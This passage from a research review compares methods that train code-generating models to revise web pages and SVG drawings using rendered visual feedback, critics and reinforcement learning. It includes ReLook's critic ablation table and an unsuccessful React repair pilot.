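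ReLook averages the scores of all versions of a page, so a bad first draft lowers the reward. Li and colleagues also found that some revisions made the page worse. When they penalized such revisions, the model learned to revise less often. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version, and otherwise lets the model try again, up to ten times. This rule raised the score on a set of 300 tasks from 25.8 to 27.9 out of 100. It requires no minimum improvement and doesn't score revisions a second time, so some accepted revisions probably scored higher by chance. Deng and colleagues guard against this by ignoring gains in similarity below 0.001.

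Guo and colleagues tested whether rewarding every step works better than simply rewarding the result. The step-by-step scheme rewarded a good first draft, each improvement on the best earlier version, and stopping at the right time. It did about as well as the simple reward for the first 250 training steps, then levelled off and declined. Its final text accuracy was 0.924, compared with 0.938 for the simple reward. With the simple reward, the model revised less during the first 100 steps, when formatting errors often made its revisions worse, and revised more once revisions began to help. By the end of training, it used about 2.5 turns for short texts and close to the maximum of four for long ones.

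IntroSVG teaches a model to critique drawings by imitating GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored and criticized 50,000 faulty drawings, and the model learned to reproduce those critiques and correct the drawings. A second stage took pairs of first drafts and made the model more likely to produce the one GPT-4o preferred. Training reduced the FID of first drafts from 71.1 to 29.8, a far larger drop than the later revisions brought. Imitation seems to have worked better here than for MM-ReCoder, perhaps partly because the faulty drawings came from an early version of the same model, so their mistakes resembled its own. But FID compares whole sets of drawings, so it cannot show how many individual drawings got worse.

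*IntroSVG* also reports that the loop helped large models with no special training. Over three rounds, GPT-5's FID improved from 35.9 to 32.7 and Grok-4's from 41.4 to 32.9. Grok-4's gain is more than twice that of the trained model, but it looks doubtful because Grok-4 scored 33.1 without any loop in the paper's main comparison. The revisions may only have made up for unusually poor first drafts.

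Two other 2025 systems extend these ideas. RRVF, introduced in *Learning Only with Images*, trains a model on images without reference code. It renders the model's program and rewards the model for how closely the result matches the original image. UI2Code^N trains one model to write a web page from a screenshot, refine it by comparing the rendered page with the screenshot, and edit it on request.

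### Leaving out the critic

A separate critic is expensive to run, so ReLook also tests its model with the critic removed after training. This reduced version can still revise its code up to three times, but it gets no screenshots or comments and has to rely on rereading the code. The table gives the average scores on the 300 tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
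|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Trained with visual rewards, no revision | 24.9 | 21.7 |
| ReLook without the critic | 25.4 | 22.3 |
| ReLook with the critic | 27.9 | 23.1 |

Without the critic, ReLook scored only about 0.6 points higher than a model trained on the same kind of visual reward but without revision. Li and colleagues describe this as successful internalization of the refinement process, but the advantage is small and could also come from better first drafts. The critic added another 2.4 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, but raised the average time per page with Qwen from 18 to 123 seconds. The critic is also about ten times the size of the generator, so the gain comes from a stronger model's help as well as from visual feedback.

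Human reviewers preferred ReLook's page to the untrained Qwen model's on 50 of 100 tasks and the untrained model's on 20, with 30 ties. This supports the training as a whole but is little evidence about the effect of revision, because the training also included visual rewards. On a separate set of web tasks with unit tests, the pass rate rose from 65.0% to 67.5%.

MM-ReCoder, VisRefiner, VFLM and IntroSVG avoid this dilemma because the trained model can take its own render as input and needs judges only during training. But the model still has to regenerate its program in every round, and VFLM was slower than the two specialized layout systems that Guo and colleagues timed.

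### A pilot that did not improve

Xu and colleagues tried a similar method on the React projects of 1D-Bench, with much less success. They took good projects, introduced small faults such as slightly wrong sizes or a rearranged component, and fine-tuned a model to restore the originals. They then trained the model with GRPO, giving it three rounds to write and revise a project. The reward was the final page's similarity to the design, or zero if the page failed to render.

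The model learned to reproduce the repair examples, but its average similarity score fluctuated during GRPO without lasting improvement. The model's measured distance from its starting point stayed close to zero for most of the training. Because this training hardly changed the model, the pilot does not show that a model cannot learn to repair React projects.

Xu and colleagues suggest several causes. The model receives a reward only after the last round, and one coding error can reduce a good page's score to zero. The model must also rewrite a whole file to change any part of it, so each revision mixes useful and harmful edits, and the final score does not show which edits helped.

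These explanations are plausible but incomplete. MM-ReCoder and VFLM also reward only the final result, and MM-ReCoder and VisRefiner rewrite the whole program in each round. A React project, however, has many files, any of which can stop the page from rendering. If all the attempts in a group fail, they all earn zero, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The pilot also had no stage in which several revisions started from the same draft, so a good final score rewarded all three rounds equally.

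The repair examples may not have suited the task either. They started from faulty projects that still rendered. The largest gains on 1D-Bench came from projects that did not render, such as the restaurant page that referred to files Claude had never written. A model that practises correcting margins is unlikely to learn to notice missing files. VisRefiner's examples also included planted faults, but Deng and colleagues added mistakes from an earlier version of the model, such as misplaced containers and missing code, because rules alone could not easily reproduce them.
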